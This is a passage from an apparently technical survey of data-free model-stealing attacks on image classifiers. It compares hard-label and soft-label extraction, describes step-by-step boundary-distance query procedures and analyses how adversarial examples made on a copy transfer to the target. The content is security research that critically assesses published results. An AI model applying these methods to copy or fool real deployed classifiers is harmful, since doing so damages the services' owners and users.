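Another option is to hold back some synthetic images and keep the copy that best matches the target's answers on them. Images from every stage of the attack would expose a copy that had forgotten the early ones. But a good match on synthetic images does not guarantee accuracy on real ones. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on defending against these attacks, has a theorem that ties the gap to the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the real and synthetic images. The basic reasoning is short. Suppose that a change to an image never changes either model's output by more than $L$ times as much. The distance between their outputs can then change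 by at most $2L$ times as much, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert + 2L\,W.$$

The attacker can measure the first term on the right but not $W$, which requires real images. If the generator's images have drifted far from real ones, the copy with the lowest synthetic loss may be much less accurate than the best copy. In Zhang and colleagues' DFME run, for example, the loss was close to zero but the accuracy stayed low.

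## What is lost when the target returns only labels

A service that returns only hard labels reveals less with each answer, but researchers disagree about how much this protects it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. All six papers they cite as comparing hard labels with probabilities found that probabilities produce a better substitute. Yet in DFTA's experiments on CIFAR-10, hard labels worked just as well. Hard labels do rule out the gradient estimation used in MAZE and DFME.

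### Why a tiny change to the image no longer helps

MAZE and DFME nudge an image and measure how the disagreement between the target and the substitute changes. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the attacker moves an image by 0.001 in a random direction. The target's probability for "cat" rises at a rate of 0.2 along that direction, and the substitute's at 0.1.

| | Before | After | Measured slope |
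|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for "cat" | 0.7000 | 0.7002 | 0.2 |
| Substitute's probability for "cat" | 0.6000 | 0.6001 | 0.1 |
| Gap with soft labels | 0.1000 | 0.1001 | 0.1 |
| Target's hard label ("cat" = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap with hard labels | 0.4000 | 0.3999 | −0.1 |

With soft labels, the attacker finds that the disagreement grows in this direction. But if the target returns only a label, that label stays the same, so the measured slope is the substitute's own slope with the sign reversed, which the attacker could have computed exactly without a query. Following this slope would also, in this example, steer the generator towards images on which the two models' probabilities are closer together.

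The label changes only if the nudge crosses a decision boundary. Here, the target's probability for "cat" would have to start within 0.0002 of 0.5. If these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one nudge in 5,000 would cross, and for that nudge the target's measured slope would be 1,000 instead of 0.2. The average over 5,000 images would be right, but the attacker needs a gradient for each image and gets zero for nearly all of them. A larger nudge is more likely to cross a boundary but gives a less accurate measure of the slope at the image.

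*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* rules out gradient estimation when soft labels are unavailable. When Zhang and colleagues tested DFME with hard labels, they rebuilt it on DaST's framework, so those results don't measure DFME's original gradient estimator.

Most hard-label attacks use the gradient through the substitute, as DaST and DFTA do, or look for disagreement between two substitutes, as DisGUIDE and KOEnsAttack do. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also lists QUDA, which uses reinforcement learning. Two other approaches extract more information from the labels, one by making many queries per image and the other by choosing better images.

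### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, recovered graded answers by measuring how far an image lies from each of the target's boundaries. A cat picture close to the boundary with "dog" should get a higher dog probability than one far from it. To measure that distance, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the cat picture to an image that the target labels "dog". Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Twenty queries narrow a distance of 10 down to about 0.00001, the precision Wang used.
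2. Send the target 200 copies of the boundary point, each nudged in a random direction. Add up the directions that gave "dog", subtract the others, and divide by 200. The result points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. Step along that direction to the "dog" side, then search back towards the cat picture. This usually finds a closer boundary point. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

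The second step also uses small nudges, but it works because it starts on the boundary, where about half of the nudges change the label.

After measuring the distance $r_i$ to every other class $i$, the attacker converts the distances into logits:

$$R=\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i},\qquad a_{\text{own class}}=\frac{1}{R},\qquad a_i=\frac{1/r_i}{R^2}$$

If the cat picture is at distance 1 from the dog boundary and 4 from the fox boundary, the logits are 0.80 for cat, 0.64 for dog and 0.16 for fox. Wang divides them by 0.3 before applying the softmax, which gives probabilities of (0.59, 0.34, 0.07). Doubling both distances gives a more confident prediction of (0.74, 0.25, 0.01).

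Labels based on an image's distance to the target's decision boundaries differ from the target's probabilities, because the distance also depends on how steeply the target's outputs change around the image. A confident prediction can therefore still be close to a boundary. But the distance-based labels worked well for training. In a test with real CIFAR-10 images, a student reached 78.30% accuracy with them and 77.81% with the target's actual probabilities. Made-up distances gave 77.04%, so the measured ones carried information. The differences are small, partly because the student also had the images' true labels and reached 77.28% with those alone.

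Without real images, the attacker starts from noise, finds the nearest decision boundary and moves the noise away from it, and repeats this 40 times for MNIST and 100 times for CIFAR-10. Wang reasoned that training pushes the boundaries away from the training images, so images far from any boundary should resemble them more. On MNIST, the noise gradually turned into recognisable digits. The attacker makes 8,000 images per class, measures their distances from the boundaries and trains the substitute on the resulting soft labels.

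The substitute reached 96.54% accuracy on MNIST and 59.46% on CIFAR-10, where the target reached 79.30%. Sanyal and colleagues put the number of queries at 4 billion, or 50,000 for each of the 80,000 images. Wang allowed 5,000 queries for a boundary search, so one search to make each image and nine to measure its distances would account for the 50,000. DFMS-HL reached 67.03% against a similar target, using drawn shapes and 8 million queries. Labels can therefore reveal graded information, but recovering it separately for every image is an inefficient use of queries.

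### Choosing images that are worth a query

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) send each image to the target only once and try to choose images whose labels will correct the substitute. They object that DFTA and IDEAL make images the substitute already classifies confidently. If the target returns the same label, the substitute learns little from the query.

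Their generator trains against the substitute without querying the target. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy for a randomly chosen class plus two terms. The first, a "harmony" loss, is the variance of the substitute's probabilities. With three classes, it is 0.22 for (1, 0, 0), 0.06 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and zero when all three are equal. Minimizing it therefore pulls images towards the boundaries, but by itself it would gather them where all the classes meet. The second, a diversity loss, spreads out the images within each class so that they cover more of the boundary.

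In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the copy reached 23.1% accuracy with the harmony loss alone, 40.8% with the diversity loss alone, and 43.8% with the full method. Generating varied images evidently mattered more than generating images close to a decision boundary. The sign of the diversity loss is worth checking before rebuilding the attack, because minimising the loss as printed, with cosine similarity as the measure, makes the images more alike.

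The attacker queries each finished image once and stores it with its label. If the two models disagree on an image, it counts five times as much in the substitute's loss. If they agree, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains the substitute on the altered copy with the same label, without querying the target again. Pei and colleagues found that the target usually gives such copies the same label. The reused label could still be wrong where orientation matters, as with 6 and 9.

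With 5,000 hard-label queries on MNIST, the copy reached 80.24% accuracy, while DFTA reached 64.42% after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 43.86% after 30,000 queries, and DFTA reached 39.45% after 50,000. But DFTA's own paper reports 61.9% after 60,000, so DFTA may be able to do better than it did in the rerun. Both results are far below what DisGUIDE reached with millions of hard-label queries.

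### Soft and hard labels within the same paper

Comparisons within one paper avoid some of these problems. The table gives the accuracy or attack success rates, in percent, that Zhou and colleagues published for DaST and Zhang and colleagues published for DFTA.

| Attack and dataset | Measure | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, MNIST | Accuracy | 97.82 | 83.95 |
| DaST, MNIST | Untargeted BIM | 96.36 | 64.61 |
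| DaST, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted BIM | 59.71 | 28.42 |
| DFTA, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted PGD | 99.02 | 99.41 |
| DFTA, CIFAR-10 | Targeted PGD | 69.14 | 72.27 |
| DFTA, CIFAR-100 | Untargeted PGD | 94.14 | 91.21 |
| DFTA, CIFAR-100 | Targeted PGD | 52.54 | 42.77 |

An attacker who gets probabilities can always ignore everything except the top class, so the extra information can't make the best possible attack worse. DFTA's slightly better hard-label results on CIFAR-10 must come from chance or from how it uses the probabilities. It trains the substitute with cross-entropy on hard labels, but with the Euclidean distance between probabilities on soft labels. The gradient of that distance nearly vanishes when the substitute is very confident, even if it is wrong. The vanishing gradient can't be the whole explanation, because DaST uses the same two losses and did much better with soft labels.

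The difference between the generators may explain more. DaST's generator loss includes the target's answer, so hard labels affect both the images it generates and what the substitute learns from those images. DFTA's generator never uses the target's answers directly, so the answers affect its images only through the substitute.

The number of classes probably matters too, because on CIFAR-100 a hard label leaves out how the target ranks the other 99. Losing that ranking should hurt targeted attacks most, and DFTA's gap reaches ten points on them. Accuracy can also fall when there are many classes. For the same number of queries, DisGUIDE's CIFAR-100 copies were about seven points less accurate with hard labels than with soft ones.

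Shi and colleagues also found little difference between soft and hard labels when they reran DFTA on CIFAR-10, but its success rates were much lower than the published ones. With hard labels and 150,000 queries, untargeted PGD succeeded 49.44% of the time, half the published rate for 250,000 queries. Shi and colleagues' own attack did much worse with hard labels than with soft ones, so the effect of losing the probabilities evidently depends on the attack.

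The loss from seeing only labels may also depend on the query budget. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun of DaST on MNIST, soft labels raised the untargeted BIM success rate by only two points at 20,000 queries, but by 20 points at 10 million. The extra detail may help little when the substitute has barely begun to learn. However, the gaps at 10 million queries are oddly uniform. They are between 19 and 21.3 points in all 18 comparisons, which cover three rival attacks, two datasets and three ways of making adversarial examples. Results from separately trained models would normally vary more, so these figures are weak evidence for the size of the gap.

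A fair test would send one fixed set of synthetic images to the target, record the probabilities, and train two substitutes, one on the probabilities and the other on the top classes alone. Both substitutes would have the same architecture, starting weights and number of training steps. The two losses would need equal tuning, and several repeats would show how much the results vary by chance. Running the complete attack both ways would show how much having only labels affects the generator.

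In a study of 180 hard-label attack configurations, Oliynyk and colleagues found that a substitute trained from scratch copies a target better if the target was also trained from scratch. They also found that substitutes match the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate target is easier to copy faithfully.

### Copying robustness as well as accuracy

Some owners train their classifier on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image rarely alter its label. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* describes how to copy this robustness too. As in DFTA, the generator learns from the substitute and uses no queries. Before sending a stored image to the target, the attacker moves it ten steps towards higher entropy in the substitute's prediction:

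$$x \leftarrow x + 0.03\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(S(x))\big)$$

This brings the image close to the substitute's boundary, and the target's label shows which side of the target's boundary the image is on. A robust target's boundaries tend to lie further from real images, so a substitute that learns where they are should also become more robust.

The paper contrasts these images with the "uncertain examples" of an earlier attack, which minimised the KL divergence between the prediction and an even distribution $u$ over $K$ classes. As printed, the two objectives are equivalent, because

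$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,u\big)=\log K-H(S(x)).$$

The earlier attack also limited how far each pixel could move, and this limit seems to matter more than the old objective. In an ablation with borrowed images, restoring the limit lowered the copy's accuracy under PGD from 18.98% to 15.90%. Restoring the old objective lowered it only to 18.26%, and even this difference suggests that the code computes the divergence differently from the printed formula.

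The CIFAR-10 target correctly classified 82.57% of ordinary test images and 47.91% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The copy, made without real images, scored 77.86% and 39.51%. A substitute that was instead adversarially trained on the synthetic images scored only 36.15% and 11.43%. Making the copy took 38.4 million queries, and halving that number lowered both of the copy's scores by two to five points.

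### Recovering the weights from labels alone

Cryptographers have also tried to calculate a network's weights from its hard labels. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues proposed a method for fully connected networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The method's running time grows only polynomially with network size.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes that the attack runs in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker recovers its weights. The direct way to recover them is to find an input that switches the neuron off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes a workaround that operates across layers.

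In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, carried out the whole attack using only hard labels. Their copies of networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST gave the same label as the original more than 98% of the time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes experiments on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Ito and colleagues' networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, whereas the ResNet-34 targets in the substitute attacks have about 21 million weights. For networks that large, training a substitute is still the practical way to make a copy from labels.

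## How well the adversarial examples transfer

A copied classifier helps an attacker only if adversarial examples made on it also fool the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model stealing, states the usual assumption that if two models are similar, an example made on one should have a similar chance of fooling the other. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* adds that this attack requires a copy that matches the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers over a wide range of inputs. Yet some very inaccurate substitutes have produced adversarial examples that fool the target, so researchers disagree about what the two models need to share.

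### DaST's results on CIFAR-10

Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-50 substitutes to attack a VGG-16 network. DaST's substitute classified 25.15% of the test images correctly after learning from soft labels and 20.35% after learning from hard labels, compared with 10% for guessing. For comparison, they trained another ResNet-50 on VGG-16's training images. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average length of the change to an image in brackets.

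| Attack | Trained on real data | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 39.10 (1.54) | 39.63 (1.54) | 22.65 (1.54) |
| BIM, untargeted | 59.18 (1.01) | 59.71 (1.18) | 28.42 (1.19) |
| PGD, untargeted | 35.40 (1.02) | 29.10 (1.10) | 17.80 (1.10) |
| C&W, untargeted | 9.76 (0.77) | 13.52 (0.74) | 10.34 (0.74) |
| FGSM, targeted | 9.62 (1.54) | 6.69 (1.54) | 7.32 (1.54) |
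| BIM, targeted | 17.43 (1.00) | 20.22 (1.18) | 15.26 (1.16) |
| PGD, targeted | 10.46 (1.05) | 14.09 (1.12) | 8.32 (1.10) |
| C&W, targeted | 23.15 (2.05) | 26.53 (1.98) | 19.78 (2.04) |

With soft labels, the DaST substitute roughly matched the network trained on real data, although a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 would normally classify more than 90% of the test images correctly. The tie on BIM slightly overstates DaST's performance, because its changes to the images were 17% larger. FGSM gives a fairer comparison because both sets of changes were the same size. With FGSM, DaST matched the network trained on real data on untargeted attacks and did worse on targeted ones.

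The substitute trained on real data, which DaST matched, was also a weak baseline. It fooled the target with at most 59% of its untargeted examples.

### Changing the substitute's architecture

Zhou and colleagues repeated the soft-label attack with two other substitutes against the same VGG-16 target.

| Substitute | FGSM, untargeted | BIM, untargeted | PGD, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | BIM, targeted |
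|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 6.87 | 93.13 | 56.14 | 18.27 | 62.23 |
| ResNet-18 | 17.97 | 31.70 | 10.04 | 2.07 | 8.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.63 | 59.71 | 29.10 | 6.69 | 20.22 |

VGG-13 and VGG-16 have almost the same design, which could explain why the BIM examples made on VGG-13 transferred so well. Networks with similar designs may respond to small changes in similar ways even if one has learned the task badly. The size of the changes doesn't explain the gap, because the BIM examples made on ResNet-18 had larger changes (1.54) than those made on VGG-13 (1.18) but succeeded only a third as often.

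Other parts of the table don't fit this explanation. The two ResNets also share a design, but their BIM rates differ by 28 points. VGG-13 had the lowest untargeted FGSM rate, 6.87%, but its targeted rate was higher, 18.27%, with changes of the same length. That is odd, because a targeted success normally counts as an untargeted one too. The two rates cover slightly different sets of images, but that difference is probably too small to explain the gap.

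The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the VGG-13 and ResNet-18 substitutes, so VGG-13 may have been a better copy of the target. It also gives only one result for each, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed DFTA, found DaST's training unstable when they reran it. Several runs of each substitute, with their accuracies, would show how much of the difference comes from architecture. Attacking the target from an untrained VGG-13 would also be a useful check.

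### How an inaccurate copy can still guide an attack

FGSM and BIM use the substitute's gradients, which can be a good guide to the target even when the substitute's top class is usually wrong. Suppose its logits are $w_i(x)=v_i(x)+c_i$, where $v_i$ are the target's logits and $c_i$ are constants. If the constant for "frog" is very large, the substitute calls every image a frog, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 10%. For a cat picture, the gradient that the attacker follows is

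$$\nabla_x J=\sum_i S_i(x)\,\nabla_x w_i-\nabla_x w_{\text{cat}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x v_{\text{frog}}-\nabla_x v_{\text{cat}},$$

because the constants vanish when differentiated and nearly all the probability is on "frog". This direction raises the target's own frog score relative to its cat score, so it is a good direction for an attack on the target.

A real substitute will differ from its target by more than constants. But label imbalance tends to produce constant differences, because a substitute trained mostly on frogs learns to favour that class. This might partly explain DaST's low accuracy.

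High success rates may also reflect the target's weakness more than the substitute's quality. If almost any change of a given size fools the target, adversarial examples made with a poor copy will succeed about as often as those made with a good one.

Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy and attack success as "highly correlated", based on training curves in which both rise on each of four datasets. Both improve as a substitute trains, so they would rise together even if one had no effect on the other. The same paper's CIFAR-10 results weaken the claim, because DFTA and DFME were almost equally successful with untargeted BIM, even though DFTA's substitute was 18 points more accurate.

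Results from different papers suggest an even weaker link. The next table lists the accuracies that three attacks reached on CIFAR-100 in earlier papers, alongside the success rates Yang and colleagues measured when they reran the attacks for the KOEnsAttack paper in 2025.

| Attack | Published accuracy | Untargeted PGD, 2025 rerun | Targeted PGD, 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 26.46 | 95.21 | 42.12 |
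| DisGUIDE | 62.04 | 95.98 | 57.20 |
| DFMS-HL | 72.83 | 72.58 | 8.41 |

The attack with the most accurate copy produced the least transferable examples. The accuracies come from different runs, with different substitute networks and query budgets, so measuring everything in one experiment could change the ranking. Still, the result fits the idea that training on images near the borders between classes matters more for transfer than accuracy does. DFME and DisGUIDE search for images that models disagree on, which tend to lie near those borders, whereas the DFMS-HL generator imitates borrowed photographs.

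Accuracy still matters somewhat, though. In Hong and colleagues' rerun of DaST on MNIST, BIM attacks succeeded far less often with a substitute that was only 66% accurate than with the same network trained on real images and the target's soft labels. The two substitutes differed in both training images and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

A more direct test of whether a substitute's accuracy predicts transfer would take little compute. Researchers could take an accurate substitute, add constants to its logits until its accuracy drops to 25%, and remake the adversarial examples. If the success rate barely changed, accuracy would be a poor guide to transfer. They could also measure the angle between the substitute's and the target's gradients on real test images and see whether it predicts success better than accuracy does.

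### What counts as a success

Papers calculate the attack success rate in different ways. Mahmood and Rathbun formalise it as a share of the images that the target originally classifies correctly. For an untargeted attack with a size limit, their definition amounts to

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\#\{x:\;T(x)=y,\;\;T(x')\neq y,\;\;\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\}}{\#\{x:\;T(x)=y\}},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $y$ is the correct class and $T$ stands for the target's top class.

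The same attack can have very different success rates depending on which images are counted. Suppose the target classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. If it gets 400 of those wrong after the attack, the success rate is 50%. If the attacker also counts the 200 images that the target got wrong from the start, and it still gets them wrong, the rate becomes 60%. The attacker could instead count only altered images that fool the substitute. If 500 of the 800 do, and 350 of those also fool the target, the rate is 70%.

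For untargeted attacks, Zhou et al. and Zhang et al. start from images that the target classifies correctly. For targeted attacks, they use every image that the target doesn't already put in the chosen class, including those it misclassifies. Yang et al. measure the share of all their adversarial examples that fool the target, but don't say which images they start from.

The limit on how much an attack can change an image matters just as much. Mahmood and Rathbun cite two direct attacks on the same type of ImageNet classifier. The reported success rate is 92.2% for the Square attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. But Square's rate includes only successes in which the change stays within a fixed limit, while ZO-ADMM has no limit, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is the stronger attack.

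The same problem affects reruns of DaST. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 32/255, which limits the length of the whole change to 3.5. The changes in the original DaST experiment's BIM examples averaged 4.81, so the tighter limit must account for some of the drop in DaST's success rate in the rerun. The two papers are closer on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues' limit of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74, and the original DaST changes averaged at most 1.54 with FGSM, BIM or PGD.

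Mahmood and Rathbun's framework also has a condition on the number of queries, but it covers only queries made while altering a particular image. A substitute attack makes none at that stage, so two substitute attacks can satisfy the same definition even if one used a hundred times as many queries to train its substitute.

The number of classes affects targeted and untargeted attacks differently. An untargeted attack on a 200-class model succeeds if it raises the score of any of the 199 wrong classes above that of the right one, and some of those scores are probably close already. A targeted attack has to raise one particular class above all the others. If an untargeted attack succeeded at rate $u$ on a $K$-class model and its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would hit a randomly chosen wrong class at a rate of about $u/(K-1)$. For 40% untargeted success, that rate is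 4.4% with ten classes and 0.2% with 200. A targeted success rate well above that level is much better evidence that the substitute has learned the target model's decision boundaries.

### Seven attacks in one comparison

Yang and colleagues' rerun is the broadest comparison of these attacks. They tested KOEnsAttack and six other methods (DFTA, IDEAL, DisGUIDE, DFMS-HL, STDatav2 and DFME) on four datasets, using the same two substitutes, a VGG-13 and an Inception-v3, for every method. DFME received soft labels, and the rest received hard ones. DFMS-HL and STDatav2 also used photographs from other sources.

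The competing methods had budgets of 2 million queries for SVHN, 8 million for CIFAR-10, and 10 million each for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. KOEnsAttack had 2 million for SVHN, 3 million for CIFAR-10, and 4 million each for the other two. Yang and colleagues list these budgets for the ResNet targets and give no separate ones for VGG-19 and the vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate instead of relying on convolutions. The first table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD, in percent.

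| Target | DFME | DFMS-HL | DFTA | IDEAL | DisGUIDE | STDatav2 | KOEnsAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 95.86 | 96.37 | 41.60 | 33.83 | 89.46 | 94.66 | 97.41 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 95.20 | 99.38 | 57.17 | 71.55 | 95.50 | 99.66 | 99.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 97.14 | 78.12 | 52.90 | 64.12 | 99.60 | 99.14 | 99.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 64.17 | 33.95 | 33.70 | 33.16 | 61.23 | 79.60 | 82.60 |
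| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 81.88 | 74.72 | 68.68 | 70.27 | 92.35 | 87.39 | 96.73 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 95.21 | 72.58 | 73.34 | 71.63 | 95.98 | 93.42 | 97.85 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 71.74 | 50.76 | 55.86 | 55.60 | 74.55 | 70.90 | 85.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 57.58 | 34.27 | 8.48 | 24.67 | 39.35 | 17.64 | 78.23 |

The second gives the rates for targeted PGD.

| Target | DFME | DFMS-HL | DFTA | IDEAL | DisGUIDE | STDatav2 | KOEnsAttack |
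|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 88.62 | 89.72 | 17.26 | 14.40 | 75.15 | 86.10 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 57.20 | 87.67 | 27.38 | 36.81 | 69.46 | 95.13 | 95.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 85.24 | 43.21 | 27.22 | 31.81 | 95.32 | 91.48 | 97.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 34.70 | 12.40 | 12.05 | 12.78 | 31.56 | 44.23 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 3.47 | 2.82 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 29.02 | 18.58 | 42.87 |
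| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 42.12 | 8.41 | 11.81 | 9.26 | 57.20 | 43.37 | 60.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 14.53 | 4.95 | 7.28 | 7.09 | 18.34 | 14.18 | 32.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.60 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 15.22 |

KOEnsAttack comes first on every target, despite having fewer queries on three of the four datasets. Against the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, several attacks are so close to 100% untargeted success that they barely differ on this measure. Against the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, for example, DFME trails KOEnsAttack by less than three points in untargeted attacks but by 18 in targeted ones.

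Targeted attacks on Tiny-ImageNet mostly fail. If DisGUIDE's untargeted errors were spread evenly over the 199 wrong classes, they would hit a chosen class about 0.20% of the time, and its targeted attack succeeded 1.03% of the time. The same two figures are 0.12% and 0.15% for IDEAL, and 0.09% and 0.12% for STDatav2, so those two methods had almost no control over which class the target predicted. KOEnsAttack reached 15.22%, about 39 times the rate expected from its untargeted errors, so it clearly uses information learned about the target.

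Every attack was also less successful against the ViT than against the ResNet-34 trained on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, KOEnsAttack's targeted rate fell from 97.82% to 51.79%, and DisGUIDE's from 95.32% to 31.56%. Both substitutes were convolutional networks, so their gradients may differ more from a transformer's than from a ResNet's. A transformer may also be harder to copy. Yang and colleagues report no accuracies for the substitutes, so their results can't separate these explanations. Adding a small transformer to the pair of substitutes would help.

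The VGG-19 results are evidence against the rule that adversarial examples transfer best between networks of the same family. One of the two substitutes was a VGG-13, yet the targeted attacks of KOEnsAttack, DisGUIDE and DFME all did better against ResNet-34 than VGG-19 on both CIFAR datasets. This comparison is less clean than DaST's because the other substitute was an Inception network and the attacker used gradients from both.

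The algorithm that turns the substitute's gradients into adversarial examples also makes a large difference. KOEnsAttack's targeted success rate on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.20% with FGSM, 15.22% with PGD and 23.12% with BIM. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, the rates were 27.79%, 97.82% and 98.66%. FGSM takes only one step, which is evidently too crude to reach a chosen class reliably, even with a good substitute.

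### What random noise would achieve

None of the success rates above comes with a figure for random noise of the same size, but a failed run in Yang and colleagues' comparison may give a rough estimate. In that run, on Tiny-ImageNet, DFTA's untargeted examples succeeded 0% of the time with FGSM, 0% with BIM and 8.48% with PGD.

These numbers would make sense if the substitute had collapsed and gave the same answer for every image. Its gradient and the gradient's sign would then be zero, so FGSM and BIM would return the original image unchanged. PGD usually starts by moving the image to a random point within the perturbation limit, and without a gradient the image would stay there. The 8.48% would be the rate at which random noise alone fools the target.

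Yang and colleagues don't say which images count toward the success rate, but judging by this row, they probably counted only those that the target classified correctly. If they had also counted images that the target already got wrong, unchanged pictures would have produced a success rate well above zero, because classifiers make many mistakes on Tiny-ImageNet.

Larger noise could do better than 8.48%. PGD's random start picks each pixel's change uniformly between zero and the limit in either direction, so the overall change is on average only 58% as long as FGSM's, which moves every pixel by the full limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, untargeted FGSM succeeded 41.50% of the time for IDEAL, 41.92% for DFMS-HL and 42.76% for STDatav2. It is suspicious that such different methods finished within 1.3 points of each other, especially as they had little or no control over the class in targeted attacks.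 Perhaps any pattern that moves every pixel up or down by the full limit fools this target about 40% of the time.

That is only a guess from a coincidence, but it is easy to check by giving every pixel a random sign. Without this check, it's hard to know how much of an untargeted success rate on Tiny-ImageNet, or of the 7% improvement in it that Wei and colleagues report, comes from the substitute.

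### What a ready-made substitute would achieve

An attacker may not need to copy the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who make adversarial examples on another model they have full access to, without querying the target. Trained classifiers for common objects are free to download, so this is a realistic option against a CIFAR-10 target.

The closest these papers come to testing a downloaded model is a ResNet-50 that Zhou and colleagues trained on the target's own training set, without using the target's answers. A downloaded model might have learned from different images. The ResNet-50's attack success rates were 59.18% with untargeted BIM and 17.43% with targeted BIM, compared with 59.71% and 20.22% for the DaST substitute. Querying this target therefore gave the attacker almost no improvement over training a classifier in the ordinary way. The queries did replace the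 training data, which would matter for a target whose task has no public equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues compared DFTA with JPBA and Knockoff, two older attacks that use real images. On CIFAR-10, with hard labels and a budget of 250,000 queries for each attack, untargeted PGD succeeded 99.41% of the time for DFTA, 31.70% for JPBA and 30.68% for Knockoff. The results for JPBA and Knockoff are surprisingly poor, given that Truong and colleagues got a copy with 95.2% accuracy by sending the target its own CIFAR-10 training images, although they had soft labels. It seems more likely that the two older attacks were poorly tuned than that real images hurt them.

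Sun and colleagues call it "striking" that a substitute trained on images from an ordinary generative adversarial network could beat DaST's success rate. They suggest that searching the whole space of possible images is ineffective within the same training budget.

Attackers can combine a ready-made model with a few queries. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) describes CG-Attack, which learns from other models what successful perturbations tend to look like, reuses part of that knowledge against the target and adjusts the rest with queries. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it needed a median of one query, so it fooled the target on the first attempt for more than half of the images. For targets with common, public tasks, a data-free substitute adds much to the danger only if it beats results like this. KOEnsAttack's near-perfect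 success rates on CIFAR-10 might beat them, but Yang and colleagues didn't include a pretrained substitute in their comparison.

### DFTA's published results and the reruns

DFTA did much worse in Yang and colleagues' comparison than in its own paper. All the figures below are for PGD with hard labels.

| Dataset and attack | Published by Zhang and colleagues | Rerun by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
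| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.41 | 52.90 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 72.27 | 27.22 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 91.21 | 73.34 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 42.77 | 11.81 |
| SVHN, untargeted | 74.51 | 41.60 |
| SVHN, targeted | 21.88 | 17.26 |

Both papers used a ResNet-34 as the CIFAR-10 target. The rerun used 8 million queries, 32 times the 250,000 that Zhang and colleagues used, but the attack did about half as well. A separate rerun by Shi and colleagues, with 150,000 queries, also reached only about half the published rate.

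Several differences in set-up might explain the gap:

- **The size limit.** Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' paper states no limit, and the conference's page for it offers no supplement that might. But an unusually tight limit would have held back every attack, and five of the seven reached 78% or more on the same target. Shi and colleagues also used 8/255 and still found a low rate.
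- **The substitute.** DFTA's own experiments used a single ResNet-18, which has the same design as the target, while the rerun used the VGG-13 and Inception-v3 pair. A mismatch in design could lower the rate. However, DFTA reached only 57.17% against the VGG-19 target, where one of the two substitutes did match.
- **The count of queries.** DFTA's paper is inconsistent about how many images it sends per epoch, so its true total could be several times 250,000. Even then it would probably be well short of 8 million.
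- **The learning rates.** Zhang and colleagues trained the generator at a rate of 0.001 and the substitute at 0.01. Yang and colleagues list 0.0001 and 0.1.

The generator's learning rate deserves the most attention. DFTA and IDEAL both restart the generator in every epoch and train it for only a few rounds, ten for CIFAR-10. With the Adam optimizer, ten rounds at a tenth of the usual rate would move the weights about as far as one normal round. In IDEAL's tests on CIFAR-10, cutting the rounds from ten to three more than halved the substitute's accuracy. Attacks that keep the same generator throughout can make up for a low rate over thousands of updates.

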